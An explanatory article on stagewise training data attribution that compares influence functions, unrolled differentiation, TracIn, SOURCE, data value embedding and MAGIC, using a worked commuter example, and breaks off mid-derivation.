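# Stagewise data attribution: how the influence of training data changes across the phases of training

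## What data attribution measures and where time enters

Training data attribution estimates how particular training examples affected a machine-learning model's behaviour. When an image classifier mistakes a dog for a fish, or a language model produces an unexpected sentence, an attribution method ranks the training images or texts by how much they contributed to that output. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists uses for these rankings, including detecting mislabelled data, curating datasets and designing data-poisoning attacks. Most methods give each example a single score, and most compute it from the finished model.

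A single attribution score does not show when a training example had its effect. Yet networks learn some distinctions before others, and data that helps at one stage can hinder learning at the next. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of data that helps a model learn "dog" early in training but later makes it harder to tell a poodle from a terrier. The paper proposes *stagewise data attribution*, which tracks influence throughout training and links a learned behaviour to a period of training as well as to data. Other researchers account for time in different ways, and the quantities they compute are not interchangeable.

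### Training as a sequence of steps

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) is high when the model does badly on example z. For a language model, that means it gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The gradient ∇ℓ(z; θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

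θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ × (average of ∇ℓ(z; θₜ) over the batch at step t)

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. This update rule is stochastic gradient descent. The optimizers that train large language models, such as Adam, also use information from earlier gradients at each step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one step.

The Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints, were each trained for 143,000 steps, with a batch of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*). Each run has 154 checkpoints. From step 1,000 onwards, these are 1,000 steps apart, so the model trains on about a million sequences between one checkpoint and the next.

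A commuter's guess at the length of her journey is a model with one parameter, small enough to work out by hand. She starts the week with a guess of 20 minutes, and every evening she moves it halfway towards that day's time. The journeys take 40 minutes on Monday, 30 on Tuesday, 40 on Wednesday and 25 on Thursday, so her guess goes to 30, stays at 30, rises to 35 and falls back to 30. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the guess minus the day's time, so moving halfway is a gradient step with a learning rate of one half. The same four journeys in reverse order would leave her with a guess of about 35.3 minutes, so the order matters.

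The query is the example or behaviour whose loss one wants to explain. Suppose it is a later journey of 29 minutes. A guess of 30 then gives a loss of 0.5.

### Leave-one-out retraining and the classical formula

The most direct way to attribute is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting an example from the training set, training the model again and comparing the query's loss with and without the example. An example is *helpful* if giving it more weight lowers the query's loss and *harmful* if giving it more weight raises the loss. Deletion removes an example's weight, so deleting a helpful example raises the loss. This method takes a lot of compute because each example needs its own training run.

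Statisticians worked out a shortcut for simple models in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to neural networks. Suppose training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss, and give example z a small extra weight ε. At the old minimum the average gradient was zero, and now a leftover pull of ε∇ℓ(z; θ*) disturbs the balance. The parameters shift until the slope of the average loss cancels that pull. Near a minimum, the slope produced by a small shift is the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature) times the shift. Solving for the shift gives −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ*). Multiplying by the query's gradient turns the shift into a change of loss, and dividing by ε gives the classical influence function:

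influence of z on q = −∇ℓ(q; θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The example's gradient is its pull on the parameters, which is small when the model already fits the example well. The inverse Hessian scales that pull by what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters move little in directions where the average loss curves steeply, but even a weak pull moves them far where the loss is nearly flat. The query's gradient then converts this movement into its effect on the query. The minus sign appears because giving the example extra weight moves the parameters against its gradient.

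Leaving out the Hessian changes influence estimates considerably. Koh and Liang studied a model that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of the same digit as the test image appeared helpful, though many were harmful.

Deleting one of n examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n. Suppose the commuter drops her nightly habit and instead chooses the guess that minimises the average loss over all four journeys, which is their mean, 33.75. The curvature is 1. If she deletes one 40-minute journey, the formula predicts a new guess of 32.2, while the mean of the remaining three is 31.7. This error would be negligible with four thousand journeys.

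### What the formula assumes

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single stable minimum and that the Hessian is invertible. It also treats the order of the data as irrelevant, which follows if every order leads to the same minimum. The commuter's mean meets all these conditions, but her nightly guess does not, because it ends at whatever value it has after Thursday.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions either. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one parameter, a, and then by another, b, and the right overall factor is 6, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) do equally well, as does every pair between them on the curve ab = 6. The loss is constant along that curve, so the curvature there is zero and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Large networks have many such directions. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature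 in every direction so that the inverse exists.

How much this matters depends on what the formula is compared with. Koh and Liang tested a damped version on a small image network that had not converged, and the formula's predictions correlated at 0.86 with the measured changes in loss. But their comparison runs started from the already trained parameters and continued for 30,000 steps, so they were unlikely to end up in a distant minimum. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) analysed the gap between the formula and leave-one-out retraining on tasks from regression to language modelling. Most of the gap had three causes. Retraining from a fresh start can settle in a different minimum, damping holds the estimate close to the old parameters, and retraining an unfinished network also trains it for longer, which changes it regardless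 of the missing example. For most networks, the errors of the approximation itself were at least ten times smaller. The paper concludes that the formula gives a rather good estimate of a different quantity, the effect of removing an example while the model's other predictions stay close to what they were.

That defence does not address the assumption about order. Suppose the same news item appears at step 10 and again at step 100,000 of a 143,000-step run, the length of Pythia's. At step 10, the network is close to random and nearly all of training remains. By step 100,000, the model is fluent and 43,000 steps remain. The two copies produce different gradients, and different training follows each. But the formula gives both the same score because its only inputs are the text, the query and the final parameters, which are the same for both copies. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) make this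 objection in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*. They add that large language models often go through their data just once, in which case each copy contributes to only one update.

### Four quantities called influence over time

Papers on the timing of influence measure at least four different quantities, which differ in what researchers change, when they change it and when they measure the effect.

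The **whole-run removal effect** is the change in the query's loss at step t caused by leaving the example out of the entire run. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines the altered run as one with the same initial parameters and the same batches, except that the example is missing wherever it would have appeared. It compares the parameters of the two runs, which can be done at any step. Lee and colleagues compare the losses instead and plot the difference over training. If the commuter ignores both 40-minute journeys, her guess is 20 on Monday evening and 25 from Tuesday on. The query's loss is then higher than in the real week by 40 on Monday and 7.5 on Tuesday, lower by 10 on Wednesday, and higher by 7.5 on Thursday, so the 40-minute journey is helpful at first, harmful on Wednesday, and helpful again on Thursday.

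The **single-step removal effect** is the change in the final model's loss from leaving the example out of one training step while keeping all later batches the same. Wang and colleagues call this *trajectory-specific leave-one-out* and trace it to the 2019 paper by Hara and colleagues. The two definitions agree when training uses the example only once and the effect is measured at the end of training. When training uses the example several times, Hara and colleagues estimate the effect of each use and add the estimates. Computing the effect exactly requires rerunning the rest of training, so researchers approximate it by unrolling, which means following a small change at one step through all later steps.

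If the commuter skips only Monday, her final guess is 28.75 and the query's loss falls by 0.47, so Monday's copy was harmful. If she skips only Wednesday, her final guess is 27.5 and the loss rises by 0.63, so Wednesday's copy was helpful. The classical formula, applied to her final guess of 30, gives both copies the same score, which marks both as harmful.

**Checkpoint influence** is the sensitivity of the query's loss, around one checkpoint, to a small change in the example's weight. It depends on earlier training only through the checkpoint's parameters, and it does not depend on later training. One version puts those parameters into the classical formula, with damping. Lee and colleagues rely mainly on the Bayesian influence function, which is computed from how two examples' losses vary together over nearby parameter settings and needs no inverse Hessian. Checkpoint influence is defined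 even for an example that training has not reached yet. The example's current weight is zero, and the score measures how the model would respond if it were introduced. On Monday morning the commuter's guess is 20, so a little weight on a 40-minute journey would move it towards the query's 29, which is helpful. From Monday evening on, her guess is 30 or more, so extra weight moves it further past 29.

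**Progress contribution** is how far an example's update moves the parameters towards those of the finished model. It has no query, so helpful and harmful do not apply. Nishida and colleagues take the squared distance to the final parameters before an update and subtract the squared distance after it. If Δ is the whole batch's update and Δₖ the part due to example k, that example's share is

2Δₖ·(θ_final − θₜ) − Δₖ·Δ

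The first term increases with movement toward the endpoint, and the second is a penalty for the size of the step. On Monday, the commuter's guess moves from 20 to 30, its value at the end of the week, and the contribution is 100. An identical journey on Wednesday moves the guess from 30 to 35 and contributes −25. This split into two terms assumes plain gradient descent, although Pythia's trainers used an adaptive optimizer.

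| Quantity | What one changes | When | Where one reads the result | The 40-minute journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run removal effect | Leave the example out | At every step | The query's loss at any step t | Helpful on Monday, Tuesday and Thursday; harmful on Wednesday |
| Single-step removal effect | Leave the example out | At one step | The query's loss at the end | Monday's copy harmful, Wednesday's helpful |
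| Checkpoint influence | Alter the example's weight slightly | At one checkpoint | The query's loss around that checkpoint | Helpful before Monday's update, harmful after it |
| Progress contribution | Nothing; measure the real update | At one step | Distance to the final parameters | Monday's copy moves closer, Wednesday's further away |

Sign conventions are another source of confusion. In the classical formula, as written by Koh and Liang and by Lee and colleagues, a helpful example has a negative score. In their 2024 paper, Bae and colleagues score the effect of removal and drop the minus sign, so a helpful example has a positive score. Wang and colleagues use both conventions in one paper, where a helpful example has a negative ordinary leave-one-out score but a positive single-step score. Describing examples as helpful or harmful, rather than positive or negative, avoids the confusion.

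The disagreements in the table's last column are real, and none of them comes from a mistake. Monday's journey brought the guess straight to its final value, so its progress contribution is large. But without it, the other days would have supplied most of that movement and left the guess slightly nearer to 29. Wednesday's journey moved the guess away from its final value, but without it Thursday's short trip would have pulled the guess too low. Each of the two copies also makes up for the other's absence. Their single-step effects nearly cancel, adding up to 0.16, but leaving out both copies raises the final loss by 7.5. Lee and colleagues warn that a related cancellation can occur in methods that add up an example's contributions across training, where the total may correctly describe the example's net effect but hide that it mattered a good deal at two separate stages.

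In real training runs, measured influence also depends on how it is defined. Nishida and colleagues computed both progress contribution and a score for how well each training example's gradient aligned with the gradient on held-out text from a chosen subject. The alignment score's ranking of examples changed with the subject and did not consistently reproduce the shift between kinds of text that progress contribution had shown. Progress contribution also depends on which checkpoint is used as the endpoint. Measuring distance to the checkpoint at step 140,000 instead of the last one barely changed the ranking (a rank correlation of 0.997), but using much earlier checkpoints changed it markedly.

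## How the effect of one training step carries through to the final model

When a training step uses an example, the update changes the parameters, and every later update starts from the changed parameters. The example's effect on the final model therefore depends on what later training does to that change. The single-step removal effect accounts for this, but measuring it directly requires rerunning the rest of training for every example. In 2019 Hara and colleagues published a formula that estimates the effect from a record of the original run.

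### The unrolling formula

Suppose the batch at step s contains B examples, and a second run leaves out one of them, z, while still dividing by B. Until that step the two runs are identical. The original run then moves the parameters against the gradient of z and the altered run does not, so a gap δ opens between their parameters:

δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/B) ∇ℓ(z; θₛ)

From here on both runs see the same batches, but they start each step from slightly different parameters and so compute slightly different gradients. When the gap is small, the difference between the two gradients is about Hₜδₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the average loss on the batch at step t. Each run subtracts ηₜ times its own gradient, which changes the gap to

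δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − ηₜHₜδₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ)δₜ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Every later step multiplies the gap by one such matrix. At the end of training, the query's gradient converts whatever gap remains into a change of loss:

effect of removing z at step s ≈ (ηₛ/B) ∇ℓ(q; θ_final)ᵀ × (I − η_last H_last) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) × ∇ℓ(z; θₛ)

A positive result means removing the example raises the query's loss, so the example was helpful. Unlike the classical formula, this one uses the example's gradient at the step where the model trained on it, and the product covers only later steps. Two copies of the same news item seen at different steps therefore receive different scores.

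In the commuter's week, the formula correctly gives the change in her final guess but not the change in the query's loss. Her learning rate is one half and her curvature is 1, so each later evening halves the gap. Skipping Monday's update leaves her guess 10 minutes lower that evening, and three halvings reduce the gap to 1.25 minutes. Her final guess would then be 28.75, exactly what rerunning the week gives. The query's gradient at her actual final guess of 30 is 1, so the formula predicts that the loss falls by 1.25, but it falls by only 0.47. Skipping Wednesday's update lowers her final guess by 2.5 minutes, which the formula again gives exactly, but it predicts that the loss falls by 2.5 when it rises by 0.63.

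Both errors come from the last multiplication. The query's loss is lowest at 29 minutes, but a straight-line estimate keeps predicting a lower loss after the guess has passed that point. This matters less in a large network, where one sequence among a thousand in the batch barely moves the parameters. In a network, though, the gap itself is also an approximation, because the Hessian changes as the parameters move, whereas the commuter's curvature is 1 at every guess.

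### Why some effects fade and others last

Suppose a model with one parameter trains for 50 steps on one example per step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the effect of every earlier step by 0.9. The first example has a gradient of 100, since an untrained model is often badly wrong, and every other example has a gradient of 1. The table omits the learning rate and the final query gradient because they are the same for all 50 examples.

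| Step | Example's gradient | Later steps | Fraction that survives | Effect on the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 49 | 0.0057 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 48 | 0.0064 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.072 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 1 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The effect is high at the first step, almost zero at the second, and then rises until the end. In a ranking by influence, the last six examples would be at the top, followed by the first example. This order comes from the large initial gradient and the number of steps that remain, not from the content of the examples, so a high score for late data can reflect little more than its position. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in the training of a Pythia model.

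Decay depends on curvature. A parameter that affects only how the model handles one rare word gets no gradient from texts without that word, whatever the parameter's value, so the curvature from those texts is zero and the multiplier is 1. If the word never comes up again, a push from step 1 is still there in full at step 50. A network has both steep directions and flat ones like this. An example at step 25 with a gradient of 1 in each direction leaves 0.07 of its push in the steep direction and all of it in the flat one. How much of the example's effect on a query remains depends on which of the two directions the query's gradient points along.

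Effects can also grow, because the multiplier exceeds 1 where the loss curves downwards (negative curvature). In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) differentiated through 30,518 steps of a small language model's training. The signal grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step and overflowed the computer's number format. Over a run of that length, growth of 0.4% per step compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³.

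### One backward pass for each query

Hara and colleagues evaluate the formula from left to right. They start with the query's final gradient, multiply it by the matrix for the last step, then by the matrix for the step before, and so on back to the beginning. At each step they take the dot product of this backward signal with the gradients of the examples in the batch. For the commuter, the signal is 1 on Thursday, a half on Wednesday, a quarter on Tuesday and an eighth on Monday. One pass gives the scores of all training examples for one query, whereas working from right to left, by following each example's push forward through the rest of training, takes a separate pass for every example. The backward pass requires only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which software can compute directly without forming the full Hessian.

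Storage is the main obstacle, because the backward pass needs the parameters from every step. A model with 410 million parameters takes 1.64 gigabytes at four bytes each, so saving a copy at each of the 143,000 steps of a Pythia run would take about 235 terabytes. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model used for exact unrolling by 2024 had 300,000 parameters. For larger models, Hara and colleagues considered unrolling only the last epoch (the last full pass through the training set), which saves space but leaves out all earlier training.

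Hara and colleagues tested the estimates on samples of 200 training examples, drawn from tabular, text and image datasets. They retrained a logistic regression and a small neural network without each example in turn, and report that the method identifies influential examples accurately. For losses with a single, well-curved minimum, they proved an upper limit on the error that shrinks as more steps follow. For other losses, including those of deep networks, the limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. Wang and colleagues later proved a limit that does not depend on the length of training, under assumptions that include a learning rate that falls over the run. These limits are worst-case guarantees and don't give the size of the error in an actual run.

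### TracIn adds up immediate effects

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which needs less compute because it drops the product. TracIn tracks how the query's loss changes at each step that uses a training example. If a step trains on z alone, it lowers the query's loss by about η∇ℓ(z; θₜ)ᵀ∇ℓ(q; θₜ). The example is helpful if the two gradients point in similar directions and harmful if they point in opposite ones. Both gradients are computed at the same θₜ, so the estimate for that step doesn't depend on later steps.

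In its ideal form, TracIn attributes each change in the query's loss to exactly one training example, and the changes add up to the total change over training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, explains that this form requires every batch to hold a single example and the optimizer to be plain gradient descent without momentum. The commuter's week meets these conditions. Monday's journey lowers the query's loss from 40.5 to 0.5, Tuesday's leaves it unchanged, Wednesday's raises it to 18, and Thursday's brings it back to 0.5. These changes add up to a reduction of 40, the total improvement over the week.

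In this ledger, Monday's 40-minute journey is helpful and Wednesday's is harmful, the reverse of their single-step removal effects. The ledger credits Monday's journey with an improvement that the rest of the week would largely have produced anyway. It shows what changed the loss on Monday, but measuring the effect of Monday's journey on the final guess requires the unrolling formula.

Real training uses large batches, and nobody saves every step, so the practical version adds up gradient products at saved checkpoints:

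TracIn score = sum over checkpoints c of η_c ∇ℓ(z; θ_c)ᵀ∇ℓ(q; θ_c)

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) states that this sum assumes training uses every example once between consecutive checkpoints. That assumption fails when a language model goes through its data only once. Training used each text at a single step, yet the text's score includes a term for every checkpoint, even those from before the model had seen it. Those earlier terms describe the effect the text would have had if training had used it then. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate, and *Unlearning Traces* notes that a few examples with unusually large gradients can receive exaggerated scores.

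In the 50-step run, leaving out the product changes which example appears to matter most to the finished model. If the query's gradient stays at 1 throughout and every step is a checkpoint, the immediate effect is 100 for the first example and 1 for each of the others. Unrolling gives 0.57 for the first and 1 for the last. HyDRA, a method from 2021, uses the query's final gradient but sets all the later Hessians to zero, so in this run it also gives scores of 100 and 1. Bae and colleagues found in their experiments that an accurate approximation of the Hessian was important for good attribution.

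### SOURCE replaces the steps with averages

SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, approximates the product of the per-step matrices by dividing training into a few segments and assuming that gradients and curvature stay around a fixed average within each. The matrices for a segment of K steps then multiply out to roughly exp(−ηKH), where η and H are the segment's average learning rate and Hessian. In a direction of curvature σ, the segment therefore preserves a fraction exp(−ηKσ) of any effect present at its start. Earlier effects fade much faster in directions of high curvature than in directions of low curvature. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 50 steps, 0.7% of an effect survives where the curvature is 1, and 99.5% survives where it is 0.001.

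The same averaging gives the effect of examples used within the segment. In place of the classical formula's 1/σ, SOURCE multiplies an example's average gradient by

(1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

For a curvature of 1, this comes to 0.99, close to the classical value of 1. For a curvature of 0.001, it is about 5, while the classical formula gives 1,000. The classical value is how far a steady pull would move the parameter if training continued until the forces balanced. But 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 can move a parameter by at most 5 times the pull, even when the loss is very flat.

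Bae and colleagues show that their expression behaves much like 1/(σ + λ), where the damping constant λ equals 1/(ηK). Here λ is 0.2, and a longer run would make it smaller. Users of the classical formula normally tune λ by hand, but in SOURCE the learning rate and number of steps determine it. With a single segment, SOURCE is approximately a damped classical influence function.

SOURCE estimates the average effect of using an example somewhere in a segment, over the possible orders of the data, so it loses the example's exact position. If one segment covers the whole 50-step run, every unit gradient scores about 0.20, whether training used it at step 2 or step 50. With two segments of 25 steps, the score is 0.03 in the first half and 0.37 in the second. Using more segments gives finer timing but requires more computation. The method also treats the gradients and Hessians at different steps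 as statistically independent, although successive steps start from nearly the same parameters.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments. With C checkpoints, SOURCE takes about C times as much computation as a classical influence function with the same approximation of the Hessian. They also describe a variant that reduces the computation by averaging the parameters within each segment and computing the curvature once per segment. They tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters by removing groups of examples, retraining, and comparing the measured changes with the predictions. SOURCE predicted the changes better than existing methods, with a clear advantage for networks that had not converged and for those trained in several stages.

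### Data value embedding and the effect of similar data

Wang and colleagues rearrange the unrolling formula so that one calculation can be reused for every query. Only the final gradient in the formula depends on the query. The rest (the learning rate, the product and the example's gradient) is a vector that describes how using the example at that step changed the final parameters. They call this vector the *data value embedding*. Once they have stored it, scoring the example for a new query takes a single dot product.

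To compute the vectors they approximate each batch's Hessian from the gradients of the examples in it. For an example with gradient g at step s, this gives a recursion that runs from the last step to the first:

embedding = ηₛg − ηₛ × (sum over all later examples of (g′·g) × that example's embedding)

g′ is the later example's gradient at the time training used it. The first term is the example's immediate effect on the parameters, and the second subtracts part of that effect for every later example whose gradient lies along the same direction. In the 50-step run, the example at step 50 has an embedding of 0.1. The example at step 49 has 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the one at step 48 has 0.1 − 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.09) = 0.081. Each step back multiplies the embedding by 0.9, as before, so the decay in that run comes from later examples that change the same parameter.

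Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a text about quantum computing. If many more texts on the subject follow, the first one has little effect on the final model, because the later ones would have taught the model the same material anyway. If it remains one of only a few, its effect lasts. They distinguish this from forgetting, since the model may still know the subject well at the end, and the low score means only that it would have known it without the first text. By the same mathematics, a later example with exactly the opposite gradient subtracts just as much from the first text's effect as one with the same gradient, because the dot product and the later example's embedding both change sign.

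Early scores are very sensitive to the size of later gradients. If the gradients from step 2 onwards were 0.5 instead of 1, the approximate curvature would fall to a quarter and the multiplier would rise from 0.9 to 0.975. The first example would then leave 29 in the final model instead of 0.57. A moderate error in the estimated curvature can compound in the same way over the many thousands of steps in a pretraining run.

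For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of its usual dataset, Wang and colleagues' data value embedding method stored about 171 gigabytes of vectors, after random projection compressed the gradients to 1,024 dimensions. LoGRA, an efficient implementation of the classical influence function, needed nearly the same space. But data value embedding processed 668 examples a second in the storage stage, compared with LoGRA's 42, because it saves gradients during training instead of recomputing them all on the final model. It treats the network's layers as independent of one another to reduce the computing resources it needs.

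Wang and colleagues compared the method's predictions with the effects of actually removing images, using a small network trained for three epochs on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They left an image out of only the last epoch in one test and out of all three in another, keeping the order of the batches unchanged. For the three-epoch test, they predicted the effect by adding the image's three embeddings. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was high in both tests. Scores from the classical influence function correlated only very weakly with the measured effects, and each image got the same score in both tests because the function doesn't account for how many uses were removed. This is good evidence that the recursion tracks the effect of removal in a small network over a short run. It doesn't show how well the method works with the optimizers people use for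 language models, because the network was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

### What happens when the optimizer is Adam

Adam and its variant AdamW keep a running average of past gradients and another of their squares. They divide the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. An example's gradient therefore continues to affect the parameter updates for several steps after the example is used. It also changes the average of squares, which changes the size of the steps that other examples cause. The unrolling formula leaves out both effects. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation and use plain gradient descent to approximate Adam, and they say this worked well in their experiments.

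Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* They trained models with AdamW, left out examples at single steps, and reran the rest of training to get the true effects. They compared these effects with two estimates, one from data value embedding's recursion, which assumes plain gradient descent, and one from a new version that tracks AdamW's running averages as well as the parameters. The table gives rank correlations with the true effects, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

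| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
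| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer helped in every setting, and for the language models it raised the correlation by 74 to 102%. The stand-in is therefore poor in several of these settings, and conclusions about timing that depend on it deserve some caution. But at high learning rates, even the corrected formula ranked examples badly. Deng and colleagues trace most of the remaining error to the straight-line approximation. Each step adds a small error that grows with the learning rate, and these errors accumulate over all the steps that follow.

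As a result, accuracy depends on when an example appears in the run. In the MNIST experiments, the corrected formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when very few steps remained, at all three learning rates Deng and colleagues tried. The ranking was worse when more steps remained. The scores for early data are therefore the least trustworthy in an unrolled record, although someone studying the timing of influence may want them most.

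One response is to estimate the effect over fewer steps. Deng and colleagues also used influence scores to choose data during training, scoring each candidate by its estimated effect K steps later. A K of zero gives the immediate effect, as in TracIn, and larger values approach full unrolling. For the small MNIST network, the best K was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Smaller updates cause smaller errors, so the estimates stay useful for more steps. However, a score with a small K estimates the effect on the model a few steps later, not on the finished model.

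### MAGIC differentiates through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids the approximate curvature and the optimizer mismatch by computing the derivative exactly. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and treats the entire run as a function from those weights to the query's loss. For Adam, the state at each step includes the two running averages along with the parameters. The algorithm works backward from the query's final loss, one step at a time. At each step it computes how the weights of the examples in that batch affect the final loss through that step, then passes the derivative to the step before. It then adds up each example's contributions from all the steps.

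Keeping every state would create the same storage problem as in Hara and colleagues' method, so the algorithm saves only some of them. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning, explains that the algorithm recovers a missing state by rerunning the updates from the most recent saved checkpoint. The number of states it must hold in memory then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

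Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that computing this derivative takes three to five times as long as training, for each query. One query on a small image classifier took 15 minutes on a single processor, far less than the competing methods they tried. A thousand queries, however, would take as much computing time as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, whereas data value embedding answers each new query with dot products. But as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, one such derivative yields a prediction for the removal of any subset of the training data. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a small random part of the data and retrained, the predictions closely matched the results.

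An exact derivative still describes only small changes in weight, and removing an example takes its weight from 1 to 0. The derivative can still predict the effect of removal if training is what Ilyas and Engstrom call smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the change in the outcome. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and adapting them can take work. A simple workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data from those first steps gets no score. In a run like the 50-step example, this would exclude the step whose large gradient made early data matter.

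### When helpful and harmful periods cancel

Most of these methods finish by adding up an example's effects across training, so opposite effects can cancel. Lee and colleagues warn of this problem in TracIn, HyDRA and SOURCE. In their experiments, the same example could help a query at one stage of training and harm it at another, so an example with strong effects at two stages could score close to zero, just like one that had no effect. They also object that relying on the total, even when it is accurate, means treating learning as a black box.

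If someone is deciding whether to delete a document whose helpful and harmful effects on the final model cancel out, a total score near zero is correct, because deleting the document will change little. But the sum is exact only for small changes in weight. For the commuter's two 40-minute journeys, the separate gaps of 1.25 and 2.5 minutes add up to 3.75, which predicts a final guess of 26.25 if she ignores both journeys. Her guess is actually 25, because the calculation for Monday assumes that Wednesday's update still halves the gap, and this doesn't happen when she ignores Wednesday's journey too.

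Hara and colleagues' method has a separate term for each use of an example, TracIn has one for each checkpoint, SOURCE has one for each segment, and MAGIC has one for each step. These methods lose information about timing only when the terms are added together, and that step is optional. Keeping the terms separate takes more storage but no more training. In the commuter's ledger, the 40-minute journey has a total of 22.5, the sum of 40 on Monday and −17.5 on Wednesday, and only the separate entries show that one use was helpful and the other harmful.

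When a language model sees each text once, the unrolling formula has only one term per text, so no terms can cancel within a text's score. Scores can still cancel when added up across a group, such as all the texts in one language, if the early texts helped and the late ones did harm. In a practical TracIn score, terms can cancel even for a single text, because the sum includes checkpoints at which training never used that text.

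Separate terms still don't show every stage that an example affected, because each term in Hara and colleagues' sum, or in MAGIC's, measures an effect on the *final* model. In the 50-step run, the example at step 2 has an effect of 1 straight after its update, 0.09 by step 25 and 0.006 at the end. The example may have mattered a good deal to the model at step 5, but its final score is tiny even though no opposing term cancels it. Measuring the earlier effect requires ending the product at an earlier step and using the query's gradient from that step.

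The formula works for any endpoint, so a full record of timing has two axes, the step at which training used the example and the step at which the query's loss is measured. Wang and colleagues built a version of data value embedding that computes the vectors for several evenly spaced checkpoints in parallel, so they can follow how an example's effect changes after training has used it. Hara and colleagues' method needs a separate backward pass for each endpoint, so tracing one query across all 154 Pythia checkpoints would take up to 154 passes.

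## Measuring influence at a checkpoint, and why it may jump between phases

Researchers can compute checkpoint influence separately at each checkpoint they want to plot, so they need much less of the training record than they would for unrolling. Lee and colleagues compute it by sampling parameter settings near the checkpoint. They also use a theory of Bayesian learning to predict that influence scores can peak or reverse when a model moves from one kind of solution to another.

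### Why the classical formula needs damping

The classical formula describes how a minimum shifts, but a checkpoint from the middle of training is not at a minimum because the average gradient there is not zero. The formula also divides an example's gradient in each direction by the curvature in that direction, and partway through training some curvatures are zero and others are negative.

| Curvature | Multiplier without damping | Multiplier with damping of 0.2 |
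|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 4.98 |
| 0 | undefined | 5 |
| −0.05 | −20 | 6.67 |

In the last row, the undamped formula reverses the direction of the example's effect. An undamped score could switch from helpful to harmful between two checkpoints just because one curvature had passed through zero. Damping prevents this if the damping constant is larger than the magnitude of the most negative curvature, but heavy damping removes most of the information about curvature. With a constant of 10, all four multipliers lie between 0.09 and 0.101, so the score is little more than the product of the two gradients, as in a single term of TracIn.

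When Lee and colleagues applied the classical formula to the checkpoints of a small network, they tried damping constants from 0.001 to 10 times the largest curvature. They also tried the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters and has no negative curvature for the usual losses. This approximation still needs damping because some of its curvatures are zero.

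### Influence as a covariance

The Bayesian influence function avoids the inverse Hessian by using many parameter settings at once. It relies on a posterior, which is a probability distribution over parameter settings given the data. Each setting's posterior probability is its prior probability times exp(−total loss on the data), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two settings have the same prior probability and the total loss of one is lower by 1, that setting is about 2.7 times as probable.

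Suppose example z now gets a small extra weight ε. Each setting's probability is multiplied by exp(−ε ℓ(z; θ)), so the settings that fit z well become more probable. The query's average loss becomes

E[ℓ(q; θ) exp(−ε ℓ(z; θ))] / E[exp(−ε ℓ(z; θ))]

where E is the average over the original posterior. The derivative of this fraction at ε = 0 is E[ℓ(q)] E[ℓ(z)] − E[ℓ(q) ℓ(z)], which is minus the covariance of the two losses:

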